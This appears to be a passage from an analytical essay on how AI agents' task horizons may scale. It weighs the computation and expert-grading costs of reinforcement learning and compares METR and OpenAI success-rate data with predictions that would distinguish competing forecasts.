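If an hour or two of work uses a million tokens, as Oxford AIGI guessed, one attempt at the search project uses 60 to 120 million, and a group of 64 attempts uses roughly 4 to 8 billion. With horizons doubling every 3.6 months, tasks at the limit of what a model can do become ten times as long in a year. Developers would then need ten times as much computation each year to collect the same number of grades, unless they reduced computation elsewhere.

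We can compare this cost with the cost of grading. Sumner's port of Bun used about $165,000 of model time to replace perhaps 6,000 hours of engineers' work, or about $27.50 for each hour replaced. At that price, and assuming experts charge $100 an hour and spend 20 hours on each review, the bill for 1,000 tasks like the search project would be as follows.

| Item | Per attempt | 64,000 attempts |
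|---|---|---|
| Running the agent | $3,300 | $211 million |
| Expert review | $2,000 | $128 million |
| Total | $5,300 | $339 million |

Free and perfect grading would cut this bill by 38%, leaving most of it in place. The estimate is rough, because ports suit agents unusually well, developers can run their own models for less than they charge customers, and the price of computation tends to fall. Cost is also a poor measure of how hard it would be to find 640 experts to work full time for a year. Still, the estimate suggests that developers who solve the verification problem could then face another limit of similar size.

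#### Answers to Patel's question

If the cost grows this quickly, Patel's puzzle is real. Part of the answer may be that reinforcement learning started as a small share of spending on computation, which developers can keep multiplying by taking resources from other uses until the share is sizable. *METR Time Horizons* says that horizons now grow about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, and predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning reaches that point. The latest doubling time is compatible with a slight slowdown, but the effect of METR's January revision shows that a difference this small is not much evidence.

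*Why is AI still scaling?* disputes the importance of reinforcement learning. It credits most of the gains to better initial training on text and other data, along with well-designed products such as Claude Code. In its view, initial training limits what a model can do, and reinforcement learning helps the model reach that limit. If so, horizons could keep growing for a while even if model grading failed. But this view also suggests the plan would add few new abilities, which fits the experiments in which self-training mainly made models more reliable at what they could already do.

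Goedecke, who suspects that developers have mostly been fixing wasteful mistakes in training, also questions whether anyone would notice a slowdown. People can easily see when a model is less capable than they are, because they can spot its errors, but once it is more capable, they have much less evidence to judge by. B would have the same difficulty grading C.

Forecasts depend heavily on how the cost of each doubling changes. Kwa notes that varying this one assumption in the AI Futures Project's model moves the predicted arrival of an automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

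### The record on real work

Developers have begun to publish how well agents perform their employees' tasks, which is better evidence about open-ended work than benchmark results. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives estimated success rates by task length. I calculated the last two rows below from METR's success curve, treating the two groups of tasks as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long.

| OpenAI's research tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 |
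|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubles about every five months, not much slower than METR's trend, but the 80% horizon hardly moves. Agents completed many more long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones. A curve fitted to two points is unreliable, especially when extended down to 15 minutes, and the mix of tasks may have changed between March and October.

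This may explain why people draw different conclusions from the same company's data. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam focuses on the 80% figures. He finds horizons of about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, the latter adjusted for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Estimates based on benchmark scores are 41 and 33 times longer. He acknowledges that METR expected a gap of up to tenfold, because a specialist works much faster than the generally skilled people whose times METR uses. That would still leave a factor of three or four unexplained, and Naam argues that the gap is growing.

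Success also varied widely by type of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% that involved launching them, and 25% that involved writing code to serve models to users. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), six models attempted real tasks from the research institute Epoch AI, and none met its standard for employees.

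This record is consistent with both views. Success on real research tasks has risen quickly, as the optimists would expect. But Reed would also expect rapid progress on AI research inside an AI company, since the company has an endless supply of its own problems to train models on.

Higher success rates make grading easier too. If OpenAI had used the illustrative 80/20 grader to filter attempts at its 4–8 hour tasks, 37% of the accepted work would have been good in March and 68% in October. Developers lose this advantage when they move to longer tasks.

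### Predictions that would separate the positions

The table lists what each position implies for the next year or two. None of the people named above has stated all of these predictions, so some are inferences from their arguments.

| Kind of work | If model grading succeeds | If practice is the limit, as Reed argues | If computation is the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long tasks with complete tests | Keeps improving | Keeps improving | Slows down |
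| Long tasks that need expert review or real outcomes | Model grades and outside checks rise together | Model grades rise faster than outside checks | Both slow down |
| Fields where agents have had little real use | Improves before wide use | Improves mainly after wide use | Improves slowly either way |

The first row is the best place to look for the effect of computation, because bad grading can't explain a slowdown on tasks with complete tests. Steady progress on those tasks would not help settle the dispute about grading. The second row can distinguish the optimists' view from Reed's, but only if somebody keeps collecting outside checks after the model grades start to look good.

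The third row will be harder to interpret. Developers usually release a new model as widely as they can, so model grades and evidence from real use arrive at about the same time. An improvement in, say, legal work after such a release could come from either.
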